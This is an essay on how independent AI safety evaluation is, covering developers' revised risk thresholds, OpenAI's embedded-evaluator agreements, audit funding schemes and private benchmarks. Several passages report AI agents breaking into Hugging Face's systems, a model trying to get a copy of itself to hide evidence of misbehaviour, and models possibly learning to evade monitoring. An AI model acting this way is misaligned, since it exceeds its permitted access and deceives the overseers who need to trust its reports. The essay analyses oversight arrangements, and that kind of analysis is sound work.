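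Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that research has doubled in speed. If Claude did 26% of the work in no time and nothing else changed, the whole job would take 74% as long, so research would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to do half the work in no time. Claude may also speed up work that people lead, so the true acceleration could be larger. But Anthropic points out in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

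The figure also depends on the unit of work. Suppose Claude leads 26 tasks that take an hour each and people lead 74 that take ten hours each. Claude then leads 26% of the tasks, but those tasks make up only about 3% of the hours.

Judge models often favour their own output, so a model that rates its own contribution may exaggerate it. The February figure is a partial check on this, because a rater that credited Claude with everything would have produced a much higher number. If the same model applied the same rules in both months, it wrongly credited Claude with at most about 1% of February's work.

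But the error rate may have risen since then. By August there was probably more work in which Claude wrote all the code and a person chose the approach, and such cases are hard to classify. If Claude led 15% of the work, the rater would have had to misclassify 13% of the rest as Claude-led to arrive at 26%. Neither monthly total rules that out.

An outside check would need a written definition of "leads", with examples of borderline cases. Reviewers with access to Anthropic's records would draw a random sample of the work, including failed projects, and classify each item before seeing the model's rating. About 300 items would be enough to estimate a share of 26% to within 5 percentage points. The reviewers should rate items from February and August in mixed order, without dates, so that a change in their standards isn't mistaken for a change in Claude's role.

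It is hard to say whether Anthropic would want the index to err high or low. Investors would take a high figure as a sign that the company is pulling ahead, but it would also give regulators a reason to intervene. The same is true of the verdict Anthropic announced on 10 November. Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading on 19 November, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays a report by Gizmodo. A company about to sell shares can be sued for hiding a risk, so the announcement may reflect the caution of Anthropic's lawyers as well as the judgement of its researchers.

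Anthropic also uses its models elsewhere in its safety work. The table of contents of its August 2026 *Risk Report* lists a review by Claude of the company's assessment of whether its models might act against human wishes. Claude may find real gaps in the assessment, but its approval is not independent evidence about itself.

### Verdicts that cost the developer money

OpenAI's behaviour in the second half of 2026 suggests that developers do not always reach the most profitable verdict. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that another model, Astra, might have reached its Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this level as the ability to find unknown flaws in secure systems, or to carry out sophisticated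 attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security rules caused significant costs and delays. New monitoring increased the computing power needed for the model activity it covered by an estimated 20%. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI later held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

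These decisions are good evidence against the simplest theory of capture, in which a developer never finds its own product too dangerous. OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results, and still reached a verdict that delayed its work. If it had followed only its commercial interests, it would probably have declared Astra just below the threshold.

The evidence is weaker against subtler theories. OpenAI acted after a public security breach, when another accident could have hurt it far more than a delay. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so withholding version 6.1 delayed the product rather than ending it. A Critical rating also has some commercial value, because it is partly an advertisement for a company that sells tools for finding weaknesses in software and working out how to attack them. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports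 that in November OpenAI let a few screened customers use such a tool, GPT-6 Cyber.

The Critical label has also changed meaning since 2023. Under the first version of the framework, OpenAI could not develop a model further if it still rated Critical after safeguards. Now the label describes what the model can do before safeguards, and OpenAI can continue if it considers the safeguards sufficient. The new rule may be more sensible, because a dangerous model with strong safeguards can be less of a threat than a weaker model with none. But it also means that applying the label restricts OpenAI less.

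Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that his company gave up revenue and substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that the company sometimes gives something up to do the right thing, but adds that it sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances outsiders can't see may have left it no choice. Such sacrifices are hard to interpret because outsiders see the revenue a company gave up but usually not the lawsuit, resignation or security failure it avoided.

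### Learning or loosening?

Developers have a good argument for revising their thresholds. They wrote the first ones before the relevant models existed, so they were partly guessing. Anthropic originally planned stricter safeguards for any model that showed certain signs of being able to survive and copy itself without human help. In October 2024 it replaced this rule with a requirement for further tests. It said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more, and now believed that these abilities, at the level it had first chosen, did not justify the stricter safeguards. A developer that kept a rule it knew was wrong, just to look consistent, would waste effort on the wrong dangers.

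Anthropic's log of revisions contains changes in both directions.

| Period | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Early signs of self-copying no longer trigger safeguards automatically; up to six months between full tests instead of three | New threshold for models that advance AI research |
| March to May 2025 | Security measures need not stop sophisticated insiders | New threshold for helping states develop weapons |
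| February to April 2026 | No unconditional pledge to pause | Regular Risk Reports; the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review |
| May to July 2026 | Harder thresholds to cross for novel biological weapons and automated research; fewer employees see unredacted reports | Anthropic discloses that it has made each redaction |

In 2026 the stricter rules cover reporting and review, while the looser ones mostly determine when a model counts as dangerous and what Anthropic must then do. This could be an honest change of approach, since Anthropic says a fixed list of safeguards proved too rigid. It also means the policy now relies on promises that can embarrass the company rather than stop a product.

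The direction of the changes doesn't show whether they were justified. If Anthropic's first guesses were too cautious, correcting them would loosen the rules without any bad faith. A record of releases without disaster is only weak evidence that the guesses were too cautious. If every model beyond a threshold had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 90% chance that ten such models caused none.

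Timing can raise suspicion too. Anthropic changed its threshold for novel biological weapons on 26 May 2026, two days before it published the system card for Opus 4.8. A year earlier, it narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. But that summer Anthropic published a system card about once a month, so a random date would have had roughly a 6% chance of falling within the two days before one. Staff are also most likely to notice a badly worded rule when they have to apply it to a new model.

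A better method is to apply the old and new rules to the same evidence. The old biological threshold covered models that could significantly help threat actors, while the new one covers only models that can replace scarce, world-leading specialists. Anthropic says the new one better tracks the danger it is worried about. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross, and objects that the system card presents the revision as a clarification.

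Suppose a model lets a well-funded team develop a new pathogen in two years instead of four, but the team still needs its specialist. This model could cross the old threshold but not the new one. If Anthropic published both verdicts for its next few models, outsiders could see which models the change had exempted and ask biologists whether those models were safe. Both verdicts would use the same tests, so the second would take little extra work.

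Outsiders can also check whether the reason for a change applies to a case that the developer is not currently facing. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that its research threshold would not count as crossed if AI merely kept progress steady. For example, capabilities might improve by 10 points a year with AI tools and by 5 without them. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress, but the rate would not be rising. Anthropic's reason was that the trend might then continue unchanged, whereas the threshold is meant to detect research that speeds itself up. That reason is coherent, and would be equally coherent if a rival gave it. A critic could still object that a company in this position would depend on AI for half its progress and would need to know whether it could trust the AI's work. Anthropic covers that danger under a separate threshold for AI systems with extensive access to sensitive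 assets.

Anthropic's later conduct also counts in its favour. It made the research threshold harder to cross in July, then announced in November that it had crossed the threshold. If the July revision was meant to avoid that finding, it failed within about four months.

But the November verdict also had milder consequences for Anthropic than under the old policy, because the company no longer had to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. If a verdict will halt their main product, executives have a strong reason to find that no model has crossed the line. Milder consequences make it easier for them to be candid, but the verdict then gives the public less protection.

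## How independent are the outside evaluators working inside AI companies?

Outsiders already test many AI models before release. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, with outside teams using their own methods. These tests show how a model behaves while it is being tested, so a model that behaves well may be safe, or it may have learned to hide its misbehaviour.

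OpenAI reported that a model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models seemed to behave much better, because they might only have got better at evading OpenAI's monitoring. Checking this requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release tests don't provide. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer with access to internal models and records, might get that access.

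### The promise and the agreements

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators with access like its employees'. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised the same, according to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. On 12 September Altman called "employee-like access" for evaluators "a great idea", as quoted in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026).

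On 29 September, OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the Trump administration. One of its four commitments was to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding".

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. The company had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how models behave, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside them.

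Whether OpenAI kept its word depends on which promise it is judged by. Its announcement refers to the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the agreements satisfy the Accord. He also notes that the announcement doesn't mention Altman's pledge, which he thinks the agreements don't meet. Transluce, one of the evaluators, agrees with him about the access. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may widen the access later.

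### Three dismissals

Two days after the Accord, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers dispute this and say they don't believe they ever exceeded their job mandates in dealing with outsiders. According to Koch, OpenAI later repeated its claim without further evidence.

Two of the three had worked with outside organisations. Tomek Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni says he learned that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. The third, Jasmine Wang, says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had made accessible to her, and reported it within minutes.

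Koch and his co-authors conclude that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. They help whistleblowers at AI companies, so they have a stake in this interpretation, which doesn't fit Wang's account. The two sides may disagree mainly about the rules. Company procedures can restrict what an employee tells evaluators even when talking to them is part of his job. Outsiders would need to see the procedures and the messages to judge whether anyone broke the rules.

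The dismissals may affect evaluations even if OpenAI's account is correct. Remaining employees have seen two colleagues with contacts among evaluators lose their jobs, and they can't check the reason either. Some will probably be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

### What the evaluators may examine

METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had already piloted an embedded arrangement at OpenAI. CNA reports that each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine how the company monitors its AI agents. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used company devices that stayed on the premises. The table compares this pilot with two of the November agreements.

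| | METR and Redwood | Apollo | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch behaviour such as deception |
| **Time** | Three weeks, two researchers | Four months, six staff | Six weeks from early December |
| **Access** | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Code, data, training results and model versions relevant to the agreed claims, and staff whom OpenAI selects | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
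| **Public result** | Broad summary of a 61-page private report | Two reports | A report on released models only |
| **May the evaluator disclose how redactions affected its conclusions?** | No | Yes | Yes |

Apollo has much more time than the earlier team had. Two people working full time between those summer dates could put in at most 32 person-days, while six people can put in about 500 in four months.

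Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Apollo's access is limited to the agreed claims and to specific models and periods.

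This approach follows principles that OpenAI published on 22 September. As Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and wants each claim to state its conditions and limits. Specific claims are more useful than a general assurance that a model is safe because evidence can disprove them. But a developer that chooses its own claims can leave out any that would fail. OpenAI also asks assessors to identify risks it has missed, which should help if they have the access to do so.

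The choice of records matters as much as the choice of claims. Suppose Apollo reads 10,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and finds no attempt at subversion. It can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 records in 10,000 contain one. If OpenAI has 10 million such records, up to about 3,000 could still contain an attempt. This conclusion requires a random sample. If OpenAI picked the 10,000 records, finding nothing would show little about the rest.

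METR's agreement gives it more freedom on this point, within a limited area. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR can sample the relevant model versions and training records, and sets its own priorities within the agreed access. METR and OpenAI have only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

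In October, METR had proposed a broader method for estimating the worst plausible behaviour of a developer's agents. Ideally, an evaluator would have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that the first phase will be "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

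Goodfire, by contrast, will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct undesired behaviour. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's help could make OpenAI's models safer, but a team that helps to fix a model is in a poor position to judge it independently.

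### Talking to employees

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects to the evaluators' narrow access. She says only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

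An approved list can reduce the chance that a problem comes to light, even if OpenAI draws it up in good faith. Suppose ten employees know about a problem and each independently has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. If the evaluator can speak to all ten, there is an 89% chance that at least one will mention it. If only three are on the list, that chance falls to 49%. If the dismissals also halve each person's chance of mentioning it, the overall chance falls to 27%.

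Employees on the list know they may talk to the evaluators, and such a clear rule could prevent disputes like the one in October. But the people with the most to reveal may not be on the list. Apollo can suggest names, which helps only if it knows whom to ask for.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns in a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which OpenAI calls an attestation, or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule makes sense because an employee may be mistaken or may have seen only part of a project, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm evidence about itself. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

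Internal messages would be a useful check because employees wrote them for one another before the evaluation. A document prepared for the evaluation might describe a warning as a false alarm, while messages from the day of the warning show that the engineers thought it was real. The messages also contain private and irrelevant material, which is a reason not to open every conversation to outsiders, but OpenAI could still let evaluators search the channels of the teams they are assessing.

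### What readers will learn

OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information" from its report. That phrase could cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns, since evaluators are embedded to see things that aren't public. Under Apollo's more specific terms, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

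This restriction will be hard to enforce when a fact is both confidential and embarrassing. For example, the number of times a model evaded a monitor might embarrass OpenAI and also help an attacker guess how the monitor works. OpenAI could honestly cite security as its reason for removing the number. It could make only the defensible redactions that suit it, just as a bank could choose the most convenient figure within a range of honest Libor estimates.

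Evaluators can partly protect readers by disclosing what they were unable to see or publish. Transluce will list the access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, so readers can take any important refusal into account. In the summer, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, so readers of their summary could not take those into account. The November terms are an improvement in this respect.

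They do not help with models OpenAI has not released. Transluce will examine at least one of these models but is not allowed to publish results about any of them. Because the rule covers good and bad results alike, readers cannot infer from the lack of publication which kind Transluce found. The rule may protect commercial secrets, but it keeps Transluce's findings from the public, even though these models may be ahead of anything on the market.

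Several developers also restricted what METR could publish from its earlier work with them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company and needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public information.

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also hears disagreements about access or redactions that Transluce can't settle with OpenAI's staff, and Transluce may approach it directly. Because the committee doesn't answer to the researchers who built the models, it is better placed to hear a complaint than the researchers' own managers are. But it is still part of the organisation under evaluation, and the procedure includes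 no outside arbitrator.

California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, and the state's attorney general claimed that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The suit gave OpenAI another reason for caution, since a company facing such a case may fear that an evaluator's report will become evidence against it. That is a reason to expect disputes over the report's wording, and for the public to want the full text.

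### Fees and access

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a workspace. Like METR, which relies mainly on philanthropy, Transluce therefore avoids the simplest version of the rating agencies' conflict of interest.

Transluce still depends on OpenAI for access, which no foundation can supply. The two plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details. A harsh report could lead OpenAI to give Transluce less access than it hopes for, even though no money is at stake.

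Shutting out a critic would also hurt OpenAI, because Transluce could make the refusal public and reporters would connect it with the critical report. This probably protects an evaluator well against outright exclusion, but it protects less against small changes, such as slower answers or access to fewer model versions, which are hard to distinguish from ordinary delays.

Each of the four evaluators has a different task, so using four doesn't by itself allow OpenAI to publish the best of four verdicts. OpenAI could still favour the most lenient evaluator when it decides whom to invite back, though its initial choice doesn't suggest that it is looking for leniency. Mowshowitz considers all four good picks, and METR had publicly declined to call any of its own capability estimates for Sol robust.

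OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds for rejecting someone who will handle valuable secrets, but OpenAI might reject a well-informed critic on the same grounds. It would therefore help if evaluators published how many candidates it turned down.

OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period that stops an evaluator from joining a competitor for, say, a year helps protect OpenAI's secrets, while one that stops her from joining OpenAI gives her less reason to please the company in her report.

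### Does OpenAI need a standard first?

OpenAI replied to its critics that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. It told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and help establish best practices.

OpenAI is right that the methods are immature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. In her view, talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. An evaluator with complete access might still not know what to conclude, and the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the same point.

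But immature methods don't explain why evaluators can't read internal messages or choose whom to interview. If anything, there is more reason to let evaluators look around when nobody knows exactly which evidence matters. OpenAI also knows what its employees can see, so "employee-like access" can be measured against that. And at least one standard for working conditions exists, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions. Transluce will use it to document its terms.

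Protecting proprietary information is a better reason for limits. CNA reports that AI companies worry evaluators could carry such information to rivals. This can justify company devices, security screening and some redactions. It is a less convincing reason to restrict conversations, because OpenAI has said that evaluators may already see source code and training data. An interview on the same subject might reveal a good deal about OpenAI, but it would usually reveal little more that is useful to a rival.

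Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of it. By that standard, none of the November agreements is independent. Evaluators working under them can still produce reliable findings on particular questions, because someone who sees a model's training records can discover things that OpenAI would rather not hear.

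### Findings so far

In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, told the company and published a summary. OpenAI says it has fixed all the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published.

Their summary appeared on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended. OpenAI needed some of that time, because publishing a weakness before fixing it could help an attacker. OpenAI also launched GPT-6 Astra during those 72 days. The findings concerned OpenAI's internal system, so they might not have changed anyone's view of Astra, but customers couldn't consider them. A deadline set in advance would give a company time to fix weaknesses without letting it choose when the public learns about them.

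Formal access also doesn't guarantee evaluators enough time to use it. When two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face incident, they had six days on site, up from an initial two, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. Outside evaluators who rely on language models this way can share the blind spots that make models poor judges of one another.

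On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. NPR credits the assessment with prompting concern in the field. Five days later, Anthropic announced in its stock market filing that it had crossed its own research threshold. The timing doesn't show that METR's report led to the announcement, but readers could compare the company's conclusion with an outside assessment.

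The November agreements have not yet produced any findings. If Transluce starts in early December as planned, its six weeks will end in mid-January 2027. OpenAI then has the right to see the report before anyone outside does.

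## Which arrangements keep an anchor out of the control of those it judges?

Under the November agreements, OpenAI still decides what evaluators can see, approves staff and reads reports before the public does. Other arrangements would take some of these decisions away from the developer, through a common fund, professional rules, tests that the developer can't see, or laws that require audits. Nobody has tested any of them on AI developers in an experiment like the one in Gujarat, so the evidence comes mostly from other industries, simulation and reasoning about incentives.

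### A fund that developers pay into but do not control

Kalkar and colleagues describe in detail how to separate payment from the choice of evaluator. A law would require companies to pay an evaluation fee in advance, based on the expected workload and on a sliding scale by company size. A fund administrator would collect the money. The administrator would sit inside the body that designates independent verification organisations (IVOs) but have its own governance, with no seats for companies or IVOs. A publicly accountable body would approve the fees and the budget.

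The plan borrows from American law. Public companies must pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees their auditors, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund the government's review of their clinical trials. These precedents show that an industry can pay a compulsory fee for decades, which the Gujarat experiment could not show. But they don't test whether assigned evaluators work, because public companies still hire their own auditors and drug companies still run their own trials.

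The administrator would divide the money into five accounts. One would pay for the evaluations, which are the largest task. Another, a protected reserve, would pay for repeat tests and investigations after incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto that work. The other three would cover shared methods and training, public reporting, and administration.

IVOs would bid for each evaluation by submitting a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee would first reject technically inadequate bids, then compare the costs of the rest, and could rotate the work among qualified IVOs. The company could object to an IVO only over a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications.

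Such objections could undo part of the benefit of random assignment. In the earlier example of five honest evaluators, a developer that chooses its own evaluator gets 78 points, while random assignment gives 70 on average. If the developer finds grounds to exclude the two strictest, the average rises to 74 and the developer regains half of its advantage. Someone other than the developer therefore has to decide whether an objection is valid.

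The fund would pay an IVO as it completes agreed stages, such as collecting the data and delivering the final report. To be paid in full, the IVO must have used certified evaluators and followed its plan, or justified any changes. It would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, and the administrator would not see the findings. An evaluator would no longer lose its fee for a harsh report, which removes the main financial reason to inflate a result.

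However, a careless evaluator who follows the plan would earn as much as a thorough one. In Gujarat, pay depended on accuracy in the second year. Kalkar and colleagues rely instead on later reviews of evaluations that are randomly selected, high-stakes or the subject of credible complaints. An IVO that did poor work would lose future assignments or its designation. These reviews are a reasonable substitute for tying pay to accuracy if reviewers repeat some of the tests, as the colleges in Gujarat did, but reviewing only the paperwork could miss invented or careless results.

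Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that could start without a new law. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, would convene the founding members and provide the first money. But a company that dislikes a report could stop paying. If five companies contribute equally, losing one would cut the fund's income by 20%, so its managers would face much the same pressure as a rating agency with five clients.

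An irrevocable trust reduces this pressure. Meta put $130 million into one to fund six years of its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta can't take the money back after an unwelcome ruling, but as Kalkar and colleagues point out, the Board still relies on Meta for more when the money runs out.

Funding alone doesn't give an evaluator access to a developer's systems, so Kalkar and colleagues would let a neutral arbitration authority make binding decisions about access. An IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding records. The company and the designating body would receive the full report, and the public would receive a statement of the result and its limits. The company could dispute the findings but not suppress them.

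The main drawback of this plan is that it needs a fund administrator, a designating body and bodies to certify evaluators, most of which don't exist yet or have no mandate for this work. Creating them all would take years, and each would also need protection from the companies.

### What professional rules demand

Evaluators can set conditions for their own work without waiting for a law. The AI Evaluator Forum published its standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the standard says evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can examine its internals. They also need enough time, enough computing power to explore unexpected results, and control over the scope, the methods and how the findings are presented.

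According to Kalkar and colleagues, AEF-1 also excludes anyone who directly owns shares in the evaluated company, or whose immediate family does. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that it also covers pay that depends on the result. These rules deal with the clearest conflicts, but an evaluator who hopes for a job or another contract with the company can have a similar interest without owning shares.

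The standard is easy to adopt, and a developer that refuses its terms risks nothing worse than bad publicity. Its lead writer works at Transluce and two others work at METR, so evaluators helped write their own rules. They know from experience which restrictions spoil an evaluation, but they may be less eager to limit how much of their support can come from the companies they test.

To limit conflicts of interest, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should disclose all financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. They are less definite about payment, and call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay.

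Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. They recommend AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as the minimum for all developers of the most capable systems. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information and an assessment of the whole company. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

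Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a developer has trained a powerful model that it hasn't disclosed. At a low level of assurance, she might ask the company and record its answer. At a higher level, she could check the answer against the company's computing records, looking for computing time that no known project explains. The level therefore indicates how much a conclusion depends on the company's honesty, but not whether the conclusion is favorable to the company. A company could truthfully advertise an AAL-2 audit that had found serious problems.

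Both sets of rules depend on the developer granting access. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that the two sides agree on access to systems, information and staff before a review begins. This makes it harder for the developer to cut off access just after the evaluator has found something worrying. In exchange, the developer could insist on company devices, security checks and logs of what evaluators do, which would also reveal any evaluator who went beyond the agreed review.

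Adan and colleagues give some evidence that control over resources matters to evaluators' independence. In the twelve evaluation projects they examined in Africa, evaluators who controlled a test's design but not its computing, data, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small, though, and the result follows partly from the researchers' definition of independence, which included the ability to continue testing without a provider's approval.

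### Tests that the developer cannot see

Logs protect a developer's secrets, but they can also reveal the evaluator's questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy too, because people can't fully trust a result if the developer could watch the test. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot with AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. According to three Google DeepMind employees, Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. This is a company's account of its own test, so an outside check of the software would make it more convincing.

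The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a programme in which developers can submit models for tests on data they have never seen, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports. The programme is voluntary, so a developer that expects to do badly can stay out of it.

Keeping questions secret also doesn't stop a developer from learning through repeated attempts. MLCommons' *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026) describes a service with practice tests for developers who are still adjusting a model and official tests for verified results. If both used the same prompts, a variant that did well in practice by luck would keep that advantage in the official test. MLCommons keeps prompts in reserve so it can rotate them.

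Dave and colleagues used a simulation to study how private benchmarks affect a whole market. Six simulated developers improve their models over 40 monthly rounds. Each model has six abilities, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety. Each of 13 benchmarks scores a model by a weighted average of these abilities, and each of 51 customer groups has its own weights. Developers can't see a benchmark's exact weights, but they can learn about them from their scores. In ten runs per condition, a language model made the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator. In another 50 runs, these decisions followed fixed rules.

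The researchers measured the gap between a model's published score and the satisfaction of customers whose needs most resemble what the benchmark tests. They compared a market in which every benchmark was public with one in which all were private. The private benchmarks weighted abilities somewhat differently from the public ones. In the runs with a language model, the gap shrank on ten benchmarks and widened on three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs.

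The change in the gap is approximately

Σ cᵢ(hᵢ − wᵢ),

where cᵢ is the model's level of ability i, hᵢ is the ability's weight in the private benchmark and wᵢ is its weight in the public one. Clinical reasoning mainly tests knowledge, but the developers had become better at reasoning because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded it more. Suppose a model scores 0.50 for knowledge and 0.70 for reasoning. With public weights of 0.65 and 0.35, its score is 0.57. If the private version weights the two equally, the score rises to 0.60, although doctors who use the model notice no improvement.

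When Dave and colleagues kept the public weights and made only the benchmarks private, this pattern disappeared. Each benchmark's gap then widened in 40% to 70% of the runs, about as expected from chance. In the runs with fixed rules, at least 93% of the original effect came from scoring the same abilities with different weights. Private benchmarks changed the scores but hardly changed what the developers built, even though one of the main reasons to hide a test is to influence what they build.

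The simulation also treats memorised answers as part of the same shift in weights, so it can't show how well a holdout set protects against memorisation alone, which was the worry about FrontierMath. Dave and colleagues chose the weights by hand and didn't tell the simulated developers to try to exploit the private tests. When they considered only customers who cared most about safety, the verdict changed for four of the 13 benchmarks. They present the results as hypotheses. The most useful one implies that an evaluator who hides part of a test should check that the hidden part measures the same abilities as the public part.

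A smaller experiment let the simulated evaluator sell developers extra submissions and early access. The gap between scores and satisfaction grew slightly in both runs that used a language model, as one would expect if developers published the best of several scores, but two runs are too few to establish an effect.

Singh and colleagues asked Chatbot Arena to publish every submitted score. Under that rule, a developer could still test 27 variants, but readers would see all 27 results and could allow for luck in the best one. But the developer would have to reveal its failed experiments to competitors. A milder rule would require it to disclose only how many variants it tested and to have the best one retested on new questions.

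An evaluator can also record the criterion before testing. In Kalkar and colleagues' plan, an IVO registers its methods, documents later changes and reports planned tests separately from exploratory ones. This would have little effect on honest exploration, but it would prevent anyone from choosing among scoring rules after seeing the results. METR's standard treatment of cheating served this purpose for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a developer that writes the criterion can still register a lenient one.

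### Who writes the criterion in law?

California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets a state agency designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) that can demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. The state sets the criteria for designation, but each IVO judges models by its own methods. The law doesn't require developers to use an IVO, so a strict one may find few customers.

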